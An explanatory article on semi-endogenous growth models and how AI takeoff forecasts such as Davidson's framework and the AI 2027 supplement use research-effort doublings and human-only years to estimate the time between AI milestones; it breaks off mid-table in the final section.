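# Semi-endogenous growth models of AI takeoff and research-effort doublings

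## What is a semi-endogenous growth model, and why apply it to AI?

A semi-endogenous growth model is a model in which research drives technological progress and each doubling of technology takes more research than the one before. Economists developed such models in the 1990s because growth in rich countries had stayed roughly steady while the number of researchers kept rising. In the 2020s, forecasters used the same mathematics to estimate how fast AI would improve once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast of April 2025, for instance, estimates how long human researchers alone would need to get from one stage of automation to the next, then divides that time by how much AI speeds up the work.

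That period of fast improvement is called AI takeoff. Tom Davidson, who built one of the first detailed models of it, asked in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* how quickly AI capabilities might improve as AI approaches and passes human level. Writers define the start and end of takeoff differently, so "a three-year takeoff" means little unless the endpoints are given. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, while Davidson mostly measures it from AI that is below human level, but already matters a great deal to the economy, to AI that can do all cognitive work.

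AI improves partly because developers use more computing power, by buying more chips or better ones. It also improves through software progress, which means getting more out of each chip with better algorithms, data and code. Software efficiency, or A, is how much AI capability a fixed amount of computing power yields. The summary of Davidson's framework published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2023 defines "effective compute" as software times physical compute, so doubling A on the same chips raises effective compute as much as doubling the chips.

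The split between hardware and software matters because the two can improve at very different speeds. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* cites estimates of two to five years for building a single chip factory. A better algorithm can run on existing chips. If AI progress ever accelerates within months, it will most likely happen in software, which is where most of the later models apply the growth law.

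### Romer's steady growth and Jones's objection

Paul Romer's 1990 model starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Once somebody has written a spreadsheet program, a million workers can use it. Everybody's income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and the growth of that stock depends on how many people are looking for new ones.

Romer also assumed that researchers' output of new ideas is proportional to the stock of existing ideas, so the same team adds twice as much technology in a year if it starts with twice as much. A team of constant size then produces constant percentage growth forever. Awkwardly, this also implies that a bigger team produces permanently faster growth. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate if they don't duplicate each other's work.

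Economists call this a scale effect, and Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized countries contradicts it. A companion paper, *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones 1995), framed the argument as a test. US growth rates show no large lasting changes, so whatever a theory names as the cause of growth must show none either, unless several such changes happened to cancel out. Research effort did not fit this pattern because it had changed enormously.

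Jones fixed the earlier model by assuming that researchers' output rises less than proportionally with the existing level of technology. A research team of constant size then achieves smaller and smaller percentage gains, so growth falls towards zero unless research effort keeps rising.

Romer's result that a constant number of researchers sustains constant growth depends on one exponent being exactly 1. That exponent, φ (phi), is the power to which existing technology enters the production of new technology. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) shows that, with a constant number of researchers, growth dies away if φ is below 1 and the growth rate rises without limit if φ is above 1. Since the number of researchers has grown for a long time and the growth rate has not, Trammell and Korinek infer that φ has been below 1, at least historically.

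### The law and its symbols

In the notation of Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, with a constant θ added and E for effort, the law is:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ

- **dA/dt** is how much A rises per unit of time. In economics A stands for technology in general; in the AI models it stands for software efficiency.
- **θ** (theta) is a constant that makes the units fit.
- **E** is research effort, the amount of research work done per unit of time, whether by humans, AI systems or both.
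- **λ** (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the team doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the team raises the pace by only about 41%, because people working at the same moment partly find the same things. A λ above 1 would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way.
- **β** (beta) is how fast improvements get harder to find as A rises. It equals 1 − φ, so Romer's case is β = 0.

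Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, θ × E^λ / A^β. If effort stays constant and A doubles, this rate doesn't change when β is 0, halves when β is 1, and falls to an eighth of its previous value when β is 3. When β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still make researchers more productive in absolute terms, but not by enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant. When β is above 1, past discoveries make researchers less productive on net, presumably because people made the easy discoveries first.

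For A to grow at a steady rate, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. That ratio is the returns to research effort, r, and nearly every dispute about these models involves it. Effort growing at 10% a year sustains growth in A of 20% a year if r is 2, and about 3% if r is 1/3.

The name "semi-endogenous" comes from the same arithmetic. Growth in Jones's model is endogenous because it arises inside the model, from research. But the long-run rate depends on how fast research effort grows. A country can move more of its people into research only until all of them are researchers, so long-run growth in research effort depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. Some economists therefore reserve "endogenous" for the case φ = 1, as Trammell and Korinek note, and call the models with φ below 1 "semi-endogenous".

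### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

The main empirical support comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, and measure both for the whole US economy and for particular industries, products and firms. They test the hypothesis that β = 0, which would imply that growth rates and research effort move together.

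The best-known example of ideas getting harder to find is Moore's Law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of 35% a year, but each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Jones points out that if ideas had not become harder to find (β = 0), the growth rate would have risen 18-fold along with the research effort.

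His estimate of β for chips is about 0.2, which a rough calculation supports. Eighteenfold growth over the fifty years he gives is roughly 6% a year. Steady growth requires λ times 6% to equal β times 35%, so if λ is 1, β is a little under 0.2.

β is about 3 for the whole US economy, again with λ set to 1, and around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. These estimates depend on the choice of λ because a steady trend determines only the ratio of β to λ. If λ were 0.5, the same US data would imply a β of 1.5.

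Some growth theorists of the late 1990s explained the aggregate numbers differently. They kept β at zero for each product and argued that a growing economy spreads its researchers over more and more products, so research effort per product, and therefore growth, stays constant. Bloom and colleagues studied individual products partly to test this theory. They found β above zero almost everywhere, which is hard to reconcile with it.

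So the direction of the effect is about as well supported as anything in this area, but its size is less certain. A β of 0.2 and a β of 7 imply very different outcomes, and the data on chips and soybeans don't show where AI software falls in that range, or even whether it does.

The size of β also determines how long growth stays above its long-run rate after a burst of extra research. Jones considers an economy whose technology grows at 2% a year, against a long-run rate of 1%. Growth falls halfway back to 1% in about 14 years if β is 3, and in about two centuries if β is 0.2. AI takeoff forecasts cover months and years, so they depend mainly on this slow decline and hardly at all on the long-run rate that gave the theory its name.

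### How the law reached AI forecasting

In Jones's model, population growth eventually limits the growth of research effort. AI could remove that limit. If AI systems do research, effort can grow with the number of chips. It can also grow with A itself, since better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models the use of machines to produce ideas. It treats research as a large set of interdependent tasks, so whatever is scarcest limits overall output. Automating some share of the tasks once raises the level of technology but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged (for φ below 1). If a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is instead automated every year, a fixed number of human researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Their effective effort then grows exponentially even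 without population growth, and Jones's law still applies, with faster-growing effort.

Under full automation, where capital replaces researchers entirely and accumulates as output grows, technology in their example reaches infinity at a finite date, provided φ is above zero. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then. If the supply of chips is fixed, progress in the simplest case accelerates if r is above 1.

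Aghion and colleagues also point out that when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, a few essential ones that resist automation are enough to prevent the explosion.

This earlier work was theoretical and gave no dates. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used growth theory to assess how likely world output was to grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Two years later, he used the theory to forecast takeoff speed in his compute-centric framework.

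That framework estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that the necessary workflow changes would be profitable and take an organisation less than a year. The estimate is the distance between these two levels of AI, measured in effective compute, divided by the speed of progress. Davidson guessed that training AI that can do all the tasks, or AGI, would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He described his evidence as weak, and it included the jump in ability from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and comparisons of human and chimpanzee brains.

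To estimate the speed, he began with a toy calculation in which humans invest more and AI does none of the research, which gave about eight years. Modelling the human investment more carefully, with some extra bottlenecks, raised the estimate to twelve. Letting AI automate research and production lowered it to five, because in his task model automating half the tasks multiplies the work done by two to eight. He then ran the model many times with different inputs to reflect his uncertainty. The median was about three years, with one run in ten below 0.8 years and one in ten above 12.5.

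Davidson used Jones's law for the middle step, where research spending turns into better software and chips. He applied it in cumulative form, counting doublings of all the research done so far. For chips, he estimated that each such doubling had brought 5.2 doublings of computing power per dollar. This fits well with a β of 0.2, but it is hardly an independent check, since he took much of his spending data from Bloom and colleagues.

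He had much less evidence for software. Efficiency in image recognition, measured by the computing power needed to reach a fixed standard, had grown by 52% a year, while research inputs in computer vision had grown by about 20% a year. This suggests 2.5 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research inputs. He halved this to 1.25, reasoning that researchers get unusually quick feedback on a benchmark and would probably progress more slowly towards something nobody had yet built. His simulations used values from 0.8 to 5.

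In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson writes that economists typically consider the semi-endogenous model the best model of research. He qualifies this in a footnote, where he explains that he found most of the alternatives implausible, so by "best" he meant that the model broadly fits the evidence and has no glaring flaws, not that it is well confirmed. In answer to readers' questions, he added that he knew of no better way to predict progress from research investment, short of investigating in detail where the progress would come from.

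Davidson also argued for using Jones's law instead of extrapolating past trends in technology. If research inputs keep growing as they have, both methods give the same answer, but a trend line can't account for a sudden surge of inputs, which automated research would be. He granted that a reader might reasonably distrust any attempt to predict progress from the amount of research. That seems the right level of confidence, because the law is a disciplined way of extrapolating and becomes less reliable the further research effort moves outside its historical range.

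The forecasts are now out of date. Davidson's median year for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors, the framework by Ajeya Cotra that he was extending. When he wrote, the largest training run he knew of had used about 3 × 10^24 operations, and he thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. He expected investors to "wake up" to AI's potential later. He called his estimates of investment and returns "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and later modellers have replaced them but kept the growth law.

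They have also moved the endpoints. Davidson wrote only a few lines about the period from AGI to superintelligence. He guessed that it would last less than a year, mainly because AGI would increase software research effort more than tenfold when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

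## Why do these models count doublings of research effort?

Jones's law gives the pace of progress at one moment. A forecaster usually wants to know how much research it takes to get from one level of software efficiency to a higher one, which requires integrating the law, or adding up the progress made at every moment. The result is that software efficiency is a power of all the research done so far. Raising efficiency by a given factor therefore means multiplying past research by a fixed factor, whatever the starting level.

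### From the yearly pace to the research stock

The law is dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ. Dividing both sides by A^(1−β) leaves the software on the left and the effort on the right:

A^(β−1) × dA/dt = θ × E^λ

By the chain rule, A^β rises at β times the left-hand side, so

d(A^β)/dt = β × θ × E^λ

The right-hand side no longer contains A, which makes it easy to add up over time. If A(0) is software efficiency at the start of a period, then at the end of it

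A^β = A(0)^β + β × θ × (E^λ added up over the period)

Tadepalli (2026) writes the law in this form in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and describes the sum as cumulative research net of duplication. Raising effort to the power λ before summing it removes the duplicated work.

The starting term A(0)^β is itself the product of earlier research. Extending the sum back to a time when software was nearly worthless makes that term negligible, which leaves

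A = (β × θ × S)^(1/β)

Here S is the research stock, net of duplication. If λ is 1, there is no duplication and S is the sum of all past research effort.

Doubling the stock S multiplies the software level A by 2^(1/β), so software doubles 1/β times. Raising A by a factor of k requires multiplying S by k^β. The constant θ, whose value is unknown, cancels out of both results.

In Romer's case, where β = 0, another thousand researcher-years would always produce the same percentage improvement. When β is above 0, they produce a smaller improvement as the stock of research grows. Each doubling of the stock still produces the same percentage improvement, so modellers who use Jones's law count doublings.

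Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5, and a team of constant size starts with a stock of 10 team-years. A team-year is one year's work by that team. Since 1/β is 2, software efficiency rises with the square of the stock.

| Years of further work | Research stock (team-years) | Software efficiency (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 40 | 16 |
| 70 | 80 | 64 |

The three doublings of the stock take 10, 20 and 40 years, and each yields two doublings of software. The first doubling of software takes 4.1 years and the second 5.9. Each software doubling after the first takes about 41% longer than the one before, because every doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by a factor of 2^β.

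Progress never stops in this example, but it is slower than exponential. Groth, Koch and Steger (2010) call this "quasi-arithmetic growth" in *When economic growth is less than exponential*. Such growth paths cover the whole range between exponential growth and stagnation.

A constant team needs S × (k^β − 1) years to raise A by a factor of k, where S is the starting stock measured in years of that team's work. In the example, a 16-fold improvement takes 10 × (4 − 1) = 30 years.

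### Reasons to expect a power law

The integrated law is only as reliable as the yearly law it is derived from, unless something else supports it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts directly from the doubling rule and argues for it in an appendix.

Part of the argument is theoretical. A field may have many separate problems, some thousands of times harder than others. If the difficulties are spread evenly over orders of magnitude and researchers solve the easy problems first, each doubling of total work solves about as many new problems as the last. If each solution also improves efficiency by a similar percentage, as algorithmic advances often do, each doubling of total work brings a fixed number of doublings of efficiency.

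Forethought also cites experience curves. In many industries, costs have fallen by a steady percentage each time the total number of units ever produced has doubled. For transistors and solar panels, the pattern has held for decades and over several orders of magnitude. As Forethought acknowledges, these curves count production, and people usually attribute them to learning on the job more than to research.

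The historical evidence for the doubling rule has another weakness, because any two quantities that each grow at a steady rate will look like a power law when plotted against each other, even if neither causes the other. Cumulative production and technology have both grown steadily for long periods, and so have AI research and AI efficiency. A real test requires an abrupt change in effort, which is what the takeoff models try to predict. Forethought considers the doubling rule much more plausible than the main alternatives, but also lists it among the assumptions that could overturn its whole analysis if wrong.

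The rule can make improvements sound easier than they are. Forethought gives an example in which each doubling of the stock of research effort brings 0.7 doublings of software. The next doubling of software then requires the stock to grow 2^(1/0.7) = 2.69-fold, so researchers must do 1.69 times as much work as everyone before them combined. If each doubling of the stock instead brings three doublings of software, they need to add only 26% to the stock.

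### A constant team and a growing one

So far, the stock of research effort has excluded duplicated work. In practice, people count researchers or researcher-years, which include it. With these counts, the effect of doubling the stock depends on how the work was spread over time.

If the team stays the same size, the stock of research effort doubles because the same people keep working. Crowding among researchers doesn't increase, so each doubling of the stock brings 1/β doublings of software, whatever the value of λ.

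If research effort grows exponentially at rate g, total researcher-years also grow at g, but the stock adjusted for duplicated work grows only at λ × g. Each doubling of total researcher-years therefore produces r = λ/β doublings of software.

The two figures agree only if λ is 1. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5:

- **Constant team:** twice the years of work gives twice the stock net of duplication. Software efficiency rises fourfold, or two doublings.
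- **Growing team:** twice the researcher-years gives only 1.41 times the stock net of duplication. Software efficiency rises twofold, or one doubling.

A crash programme does worse than either. Suppose the constant team has worked for 10 years and management then hires ten times as many people for one year. That adds 10 team-years, which doubles the plain count. But after adjusting for duplicated work, it adds only √10, or about 3.2 team-years, and software efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.7.

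Automated research might resemble the crash programme, because it would add a lot of work in a short time. Forethought's graphs of progress after full automation ignore duplication, so ten researchers working for one month achieve as much as one working for ten months. Forethought admits this is unrealistic but expects AI systems to duplicate less work than people do, because copies can share databases and coordinate more easily. When Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate the first speed-up from full automation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, they apply the duplication penalty to the number of AI researchers but not to how fast each one thinks.

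Several authors give both definitions of returns as if they were the same. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) define r in the main text as the number of times output doubles when cumulative inputs double. They say the inputs must be cumulative because hiring twice as many researchers overnight doesn't double the level of technology overnight. A footnote gives what they call the technical definition, under which inputs growing at g% a year make outputs grow at g × r% a year. Only the first definition covers a constant team, so with λ below 1 the two can give different numbers for the same technology.

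*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* instead describes r as the change in software efficiency when the number of researchers doubles. This is accurate only in the long run. Jones shows that when research effort grows steadily, the level of technology is proportional to effort raised to the power λ/β, so an economy with twice the researchers at every date has technology that is r doublings higher. At first, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ but doesn't change the level of technology.

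The difference can be large with the numbers modellers use. Davidson and Houlden add an exponent α to the law to measure how much thinking contributes to research, which also needs computing power for experiments. Their median assumptions correspond to λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give r = λ × α / β = 1.2. They describe this r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative cognitive research inputs double. But under their equations, if a team's size and experiment compute stay constant, software doubles 1/β = 4 times each time the team's years of work double.

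Suppose software has to improve 16-fold, which is four doublings, and the stock is 10 years of the team's work. The correct figure for a constant team is four doublings of software per doubling of the stock, so the stock has to double, which takes 10 more years. With a figure of 1.2 instead, the stock would have to grow about tenfold, which would take about 91 more years.

Forecasts based on human-only years usually assume a fixed group of researchers, so they need 1/β. But the historical data come from fields where research effort was growing, and mainly provide estimates of r. Converting r to 1/β requires dividing by λ, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls difficult to estimate for the whole economy.

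Most authors assume that λ is at most 1, in which case a constant team gets at least as many doublings of software from doubling its work as a growing team does. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites an estimate with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, a doubling of work gives a constant team about 1.0 doublings of software and a growing team about 1.4.

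### How large is the stock today?

The time a constant team needs is proportional to the stock of past research it starts with, so doubling the assumed stock doubles the forecast time. But nobody has a full record of past AI research or an agreed way of counting it. For example, the research group Epoch AI has measured effort in several fields by the number of people publishing relevant papers, but for a chess program it used the number of tests run on proposed changes.

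Past growth in effort gives a rough estimate of how much research has been done so far. Suppose effort has doubled every year for a long time and λ is 1. The past year then contributed about 0.72 years of work at today's pace, because effort was lower earlier in the year. Each earlier year contributed half as much as the year after it, so the total is about 1.44 years of work, half of it done in the past year.

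If research effort has long grown at rate g, the accumulated stock equals 1/(λ × g) years of current effort. Here g is the continuously compounded rate, so it is 0.69 if effort doubles every year and 1.10 if it triples. A λ below 1 makes the stock larger, because smaller past teams wasted less of their work on duplication.

| Growth of research effort | Stock in years of current effort, λ = 1 | The same, λ = 0.5 |
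|---|---|---|
| 4.3% a year (US economy, 1930–2015) | 23 | 47 |
| 18-fold in 50 years (Moore's Law) | 17 | 35 |
| Doubles every year | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Triples every year | 0.9 | 1.8 |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes the first growth rate from Bloom and colleagues, and the second follows from the 18-fold rise that Jones reports for chips. In those slow-growing fields, a team of constant size would need about two decades to double the stock of past research. In a field whose effort doubles every year, the present team could double its stock in less than a year and a half, because a young, fast-growing field has little past research relative to its current effort.

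AI research goes back to the 1950s, but if effort has grown quickly, the early decades add little to the stock. A long list of past achievements is therefore a poor guide to the stock's size. People may well assume a stock of many years simply because the field is old.

The stock can also be calculated without historical data. Combining the integrated law with the yearly one gives a stock of 1/(β × the current growth rate of A), in years of current effort. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, a continuous growth rate of 1.39 a year. The stock is then about 1.4 years if β is 0.5 and about 2.9 years if β is 0.25. By contrast, the worked example's stock of 10 team-years implies that software grows at only 20% a year.

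The two routes should agree. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, effort that doubles every year makes software double every six months, and both routes give 1.4 years. If a forecaster's assumptions about the stock, β and the current pace of progress make the two routes disagree, at least one of those assumptions is wrong, or the law is wrong. This quick check would catch a badly chosen starting stock before it affected the rest of the forecast.

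The stock's size in years also depends on which year's team is used to measure it. If effort doubles every year and λ is 1, a stock worth 1.4 years of today's work is worth about 5.8 years of work by the team of two years ago, which was a quarter of the size. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the supplement to AI 2027 that contains its takeoff model, assumes a stock of about ten "2025-research-years" for early 2027. Converting such a figure into a waiting time requires knowing how large the team will be during that time.

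### What different authors mean by r

The letter r has several meanings in this literature. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* defines it as λ/β and calls that ratio the "returns to research effort", a phrase taken from Bloom and colleagues. Davidson and Houlden's r is smaller because they multiply λ/β by α.

Kokotajlo and Lifland define r as the number of times the value of an AI's research labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative human labour. They assume a fixed number of human researchers, so their r corresponds to 1/β. They compare it with Davidson's estimates of r, which came from growing research inputs. The comparison is fair if λ is 1 and the value of labour rises in proportion to software efficiency. If λ is below 1, an estimate that assumes a fixed number of researchers should be higher than Davidson's, even if both rest on the same view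 of the technology.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1+λ−β. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, effort is proportional to A, so the two powers of A in Jones's law combine into A^(1+λ−β). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the same exponent γ and keeps r for λ/β. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) writes the exponent as φ + λ and notes in a footnote that others express the same condition as a fraction.

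With λ = 0.5, β = 0.25 and, for Davidson and Houlden, α = 0.5, the definitions give these values:

| Source | Definition of r | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | λ/β | 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | λ × α / β | 1 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Doublings per doubling of a fixed team's work, here 1/β | 4 |
| Ord | 1 + λ − β | 1.25 |

Ord's version of r is the easiest to confuse with Epoch AI's, because both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. But a reader who mistook Ord's 1.25 for λ/β would expect steadily growing research to yield 1.25 doublings of software per doubling of effort, when the true figure is 2.

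Authors who agree on the formula can still mean different things by a doubling of software. Forethought gives the example of a technique that lets developers make a language model Z times smaller without loss of performance. Running the model then takes Z times less compute, and training it takes about Z² times less, because a smaller model also needs proportionally less training data. Such research produces twice as many doublings of training efficiency as of running efficiency, so β is half as large and r twice as large if A stands for training efficiency. Tadepalli avoids the problem by stating returns for a specific quantity, such as the research output that AI systems produce per unit of computing power, because the level of technology has no natural units.

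## How is the gap between two stages of AI turned into human-only years?

To turn the doubling rule into a waiting time, a forecaster has to know how much research people have already done and how many more times that total must double to reach the next stage of AI. Nobody can measure the second number, because nobody has built that AI. In the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated both numbers largely by judgement. They gave the results in human-only years, the time human researchers would need to get from one stage to the next without help from AI.

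The human-only time is how long a company that has just reached one milestone would take to reach the next without using the new AI to speed up its research. The number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed, and the researchers cannot use more computing power to train the next AI than the last one took. They can run experiments on the new AI and use it to generate training data, since researchers already use AI systems in those ways. But the AI cannot choose experiments, carry them out or improve the training process.

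In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from 2026, Lifland said this hypothetical is useful because it lets a forecaster divide human-only years by how much faster research goes with AI. The division works because both figures describe research at the same stage, after the same easy discoveries have been made. He also called the human-only years the method's biggest weakness, since it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. A researcher can at least guess how much a tool speeds up her own work, but no company has ever stopped using its best AI and spent years trying to build a better one with human work alone.

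### The milestones

The forecast begins when AI takes over the coding in AI research, which the AI 2027 scenario places in March 2027. It has four milestones:

- **Superhuman coder (SC).** With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has human researchers. Each copy does the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster than the company's best coder.
- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR).** The numbers and speed are the same, but this AI does the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing experiments and interpreting them.
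- **Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR).** This AI is as fast and as numerous as an SAR, and far more skilled. Its lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the company's median one.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI).** At every cognitive task, this AI's lead over the best human professional is twice that professional's lead over the median one in the field.

The calculation also needs a reference point that isn't on the list, an AI as good as the company's median researcher. This AI marks the bottom of the median-to-best gap, which is the unit used to measure everything above an SAR.

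The definitions are broader than the names suggest. An SAR, for example, must outdo human researchers at whatever task would otherwise be the bottleneck. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made this point in reply to Steve Newman, who writes about AI on the blog Second Thoughts. Newman had argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that research would go only as fast as the activities that AI could not speed up. (Amdahl's law is the rule that the unimproved parts of a process limit how much the whole can accelerate.) He withdrew the objection in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, but added that he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach. That seems right, because if an SAR has no weak spots by definition, the human-only years should include the work of removing them.

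### From coder to researcher

For the step from SC to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed what the first superhuman coder might lack, then guessed how likely each shortcoming was and how long people would need to fix it. They used no equation for this step.

| What the SC still lacks | Probability | Human-only years (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing | 15% | 0 |
| Training that costs no more computing power than the SC's did | 25% | 2 (1 to 4) |
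| Training that costs more computing power | 30% | about 5 (2 to 15) |
| A scientific advance | 30% | about 5 (2 to 15) |

The first case rests mostly on people's poor record of guessing which skills will be hard to automate. A great engineer and a great scientist may differ mainly in what they know. If so, an AI that masters engineering may also be good at science.

In the two middle cases, researchers have to build new training environments, which are simulated tasks for the AI to practise on. These could include managing a team of superhuman coders, replicating a paper, or predicting the result of an experiment before it runs. If the environments need more computing power than the SC's training did, the work takes longer, because researchers can't buy more in this hypothetical and first have to find better algorithms that reduce the computing power that training needs.

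Such tasks are also hard to grade because, while a test can show whether code runs, no test quickly shows whether a research idea was good. The problem becomes scientific if the methods that worked for coding don't carry over, or if research requires learning from much less data than current methods allow. In that case, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that solving it would take years but not decades. Their precedent was game-playing AI, where going from AlphaGo to the far more data-efficient EfficientZero took about a decade by their count.

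The forecast summarises the table as a 15% chance of zero years and otherwise a median of 4, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10. With the zeros included, the median is about 3.4. A later passage puts the 90th percentile at 20 years instead of 10. Mixing the non-zero cases in the stated proportions gives a 90th percentile of roughly 12, so the table's figure of 10 is closer.

These estimates assume that a superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason that most obstacles serious enough to prevent an SAR around then would have prevented the SC too. The estimates therefore describe a world in which AI progress has already been fast, and they may not apply to an SC that arrived in 2035.

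In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman called the estimate of 1.5 to 10 years unreasonably short for a milestone as broad as SAR, while Greenblatt thought the forecast's human-only times were in general somewhat too long. Newman had also invoked Hofstadter's law, the joking rule that everything takes longer than expected, even when one allows for Hofstadter's law. Greenblatt answered that unforeseen trouble would slow people and AI systems alike, leaving the ratio between their speeds unchanged, but he agreed that it could lengthen the human-only years. The case table doesn't settle the disagreement, because every entry is a guess about how long an unfamiliar project would take.

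There is little published criticism of these numbers. The widely discussed *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* covers only when the superhuman coder arrives, not the steps after it.

### From the best researcher to a superintelligent one

For the step from SAR to SIAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland did use a model. They assumed that skill among the company's researchers follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the value of a researcher's work follows a bell curve. Each step of a given size up the skill scale then multiplies the value of the work by the same factor. If the step from the median researcher to the best multiplies it by five, an SIAR, which is two more steps of that size above the best researcher, is worth 25 of the best.

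They also applied the doubling rule to the value of the AI's labour, so each doubling of the research stock multiplies that value by a fixed factor. Together, the two assumptions imply that equal steps in skill require equal numbers of doublings. The skill gap between SAR and SIAR is twice the gap between the median researcher and an SAR, so crossing it takes twice as many doublings.

Let S be the stock when AI first matches the median researcher, in years of the team's work, and let H be the human-only years from there to an SAR. During those years the stock grows from S to S + H, a factor of (S + H)/S. Reaching an SIAR means multiplying the stock by that factor twice more. The team starts the step with a stock of S + H, so the years it has to add are

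(S + H) × [((S + H)/S)² − 1]

The central case has S = 10 and H = 5. The stock grew by half in the first step, from 10 to 15, and has to grow by half twice more, to 22.5 and then 33.75. That takes 18.75 years, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round to 19. Doubling H to 10 more than triples this time, to 60 years, because the stock then doubles from 10 to 20 in the first step and has to double twice more, to 80.

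The H of 5 comes from the case table. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the four years from SC to SAR and added a little, because they expected AI to match the median researcher slightly before it became a superhuman coder. An SC with weak research taste can still be as useful as a median researcher if its coding is good enough. They put this extra time at up to three calendar months and converted this to up to three human-only years, because an SC makes software progress five times faster. Three months at five times the speed is only 15 human-only months. The error matters little, since an H of 4.5 would still give about 16 years.

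Their uncertainty about H matters much more. They gave it an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years and kept S at 10 for simplicity. H is then the only uncertain input, and a longer H always means a longer next step, so the ends of one interval translate directly into the ends of the other:

- **H = 1:** 11 × (1.1² − 1) = 2.3 years
- **H = 25:** 35 × (3.5² − 1) = 394 years

The published interval, from a simulation, is 2.3 to 380. The uncertainty grows from 25-fold for the first step to 170-fold for the second.

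Three forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to AI 2027, estimated the same step without being tied to this formula. Assuming an SAR arrives in 2027, their combined estimate was 11.5 years, with a range of 1.75 to 27. Their low and middle figures are close to the formula's, but their high figure is a fourteenth of the formula's. With S at 10, the formula gives 27 years only if H is about 6.3, so the forecasters in effect gave little weight to the long first steps that produce answers in the hundreds of years.

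In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025), FutureSearch expected the developments to come much later than they do in AI 2027, partly because experiments can take weeks or months to give results. Its forecasters also expected the step from SAR to SIAR to take more calendar time than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, even though they estimated fewer human-only years for it. They must therefore have been counting on a much smaller speed-up from AI.

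### From AI research to every cognitive task

The last step, from SIAR to ASI, has the weakest support and the largest numbers. Newman wrote that he could not interpret the argument for it. Lifland then restated the argument in the comments, saying that if SAR to SIAR takes N doublings of the stock, SIAR to ASI takes about 1.25N, which he raised to 1.5N.

The 1.25 has two parts, the first of which can be counted in gaps between the median and best researchers at a leading AI company. The ASI definition uses the median professional in the whole field, who is weaker than the company's median researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland placed the field's median slightly above the company's worst researcher. If the worst is as far below the company's median as the best is above it, the field's median-to-best gap is nearly two company gaps. An ASI is twice that distance above the best human, or nearly four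 company gaps. An SIAR is already two company gaps above the best human, so the remaining distance is a bit less than two gaps, or a bit less than one SAR-to-SIAR jump.

The second part, about half a jump, is for extending superhuman ability from AI research to everything else. The total of 1.25 became 1.5 because Lifland expected returns to fall as AI approached the limits of intelligence. (The published forecast has returns "increasing" at this point, which would call for an adjustment the other way. Lifland's comment has them decreasing.)

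At the median inputs, the three steps work out as follows:

| Step | Stock at the start | Stock multiplies by | Human-only years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher to SAR | 10 | 1.5 | 5 |
| SAR to SIAR | 15 | 1.5² = 2.25 | 19 |
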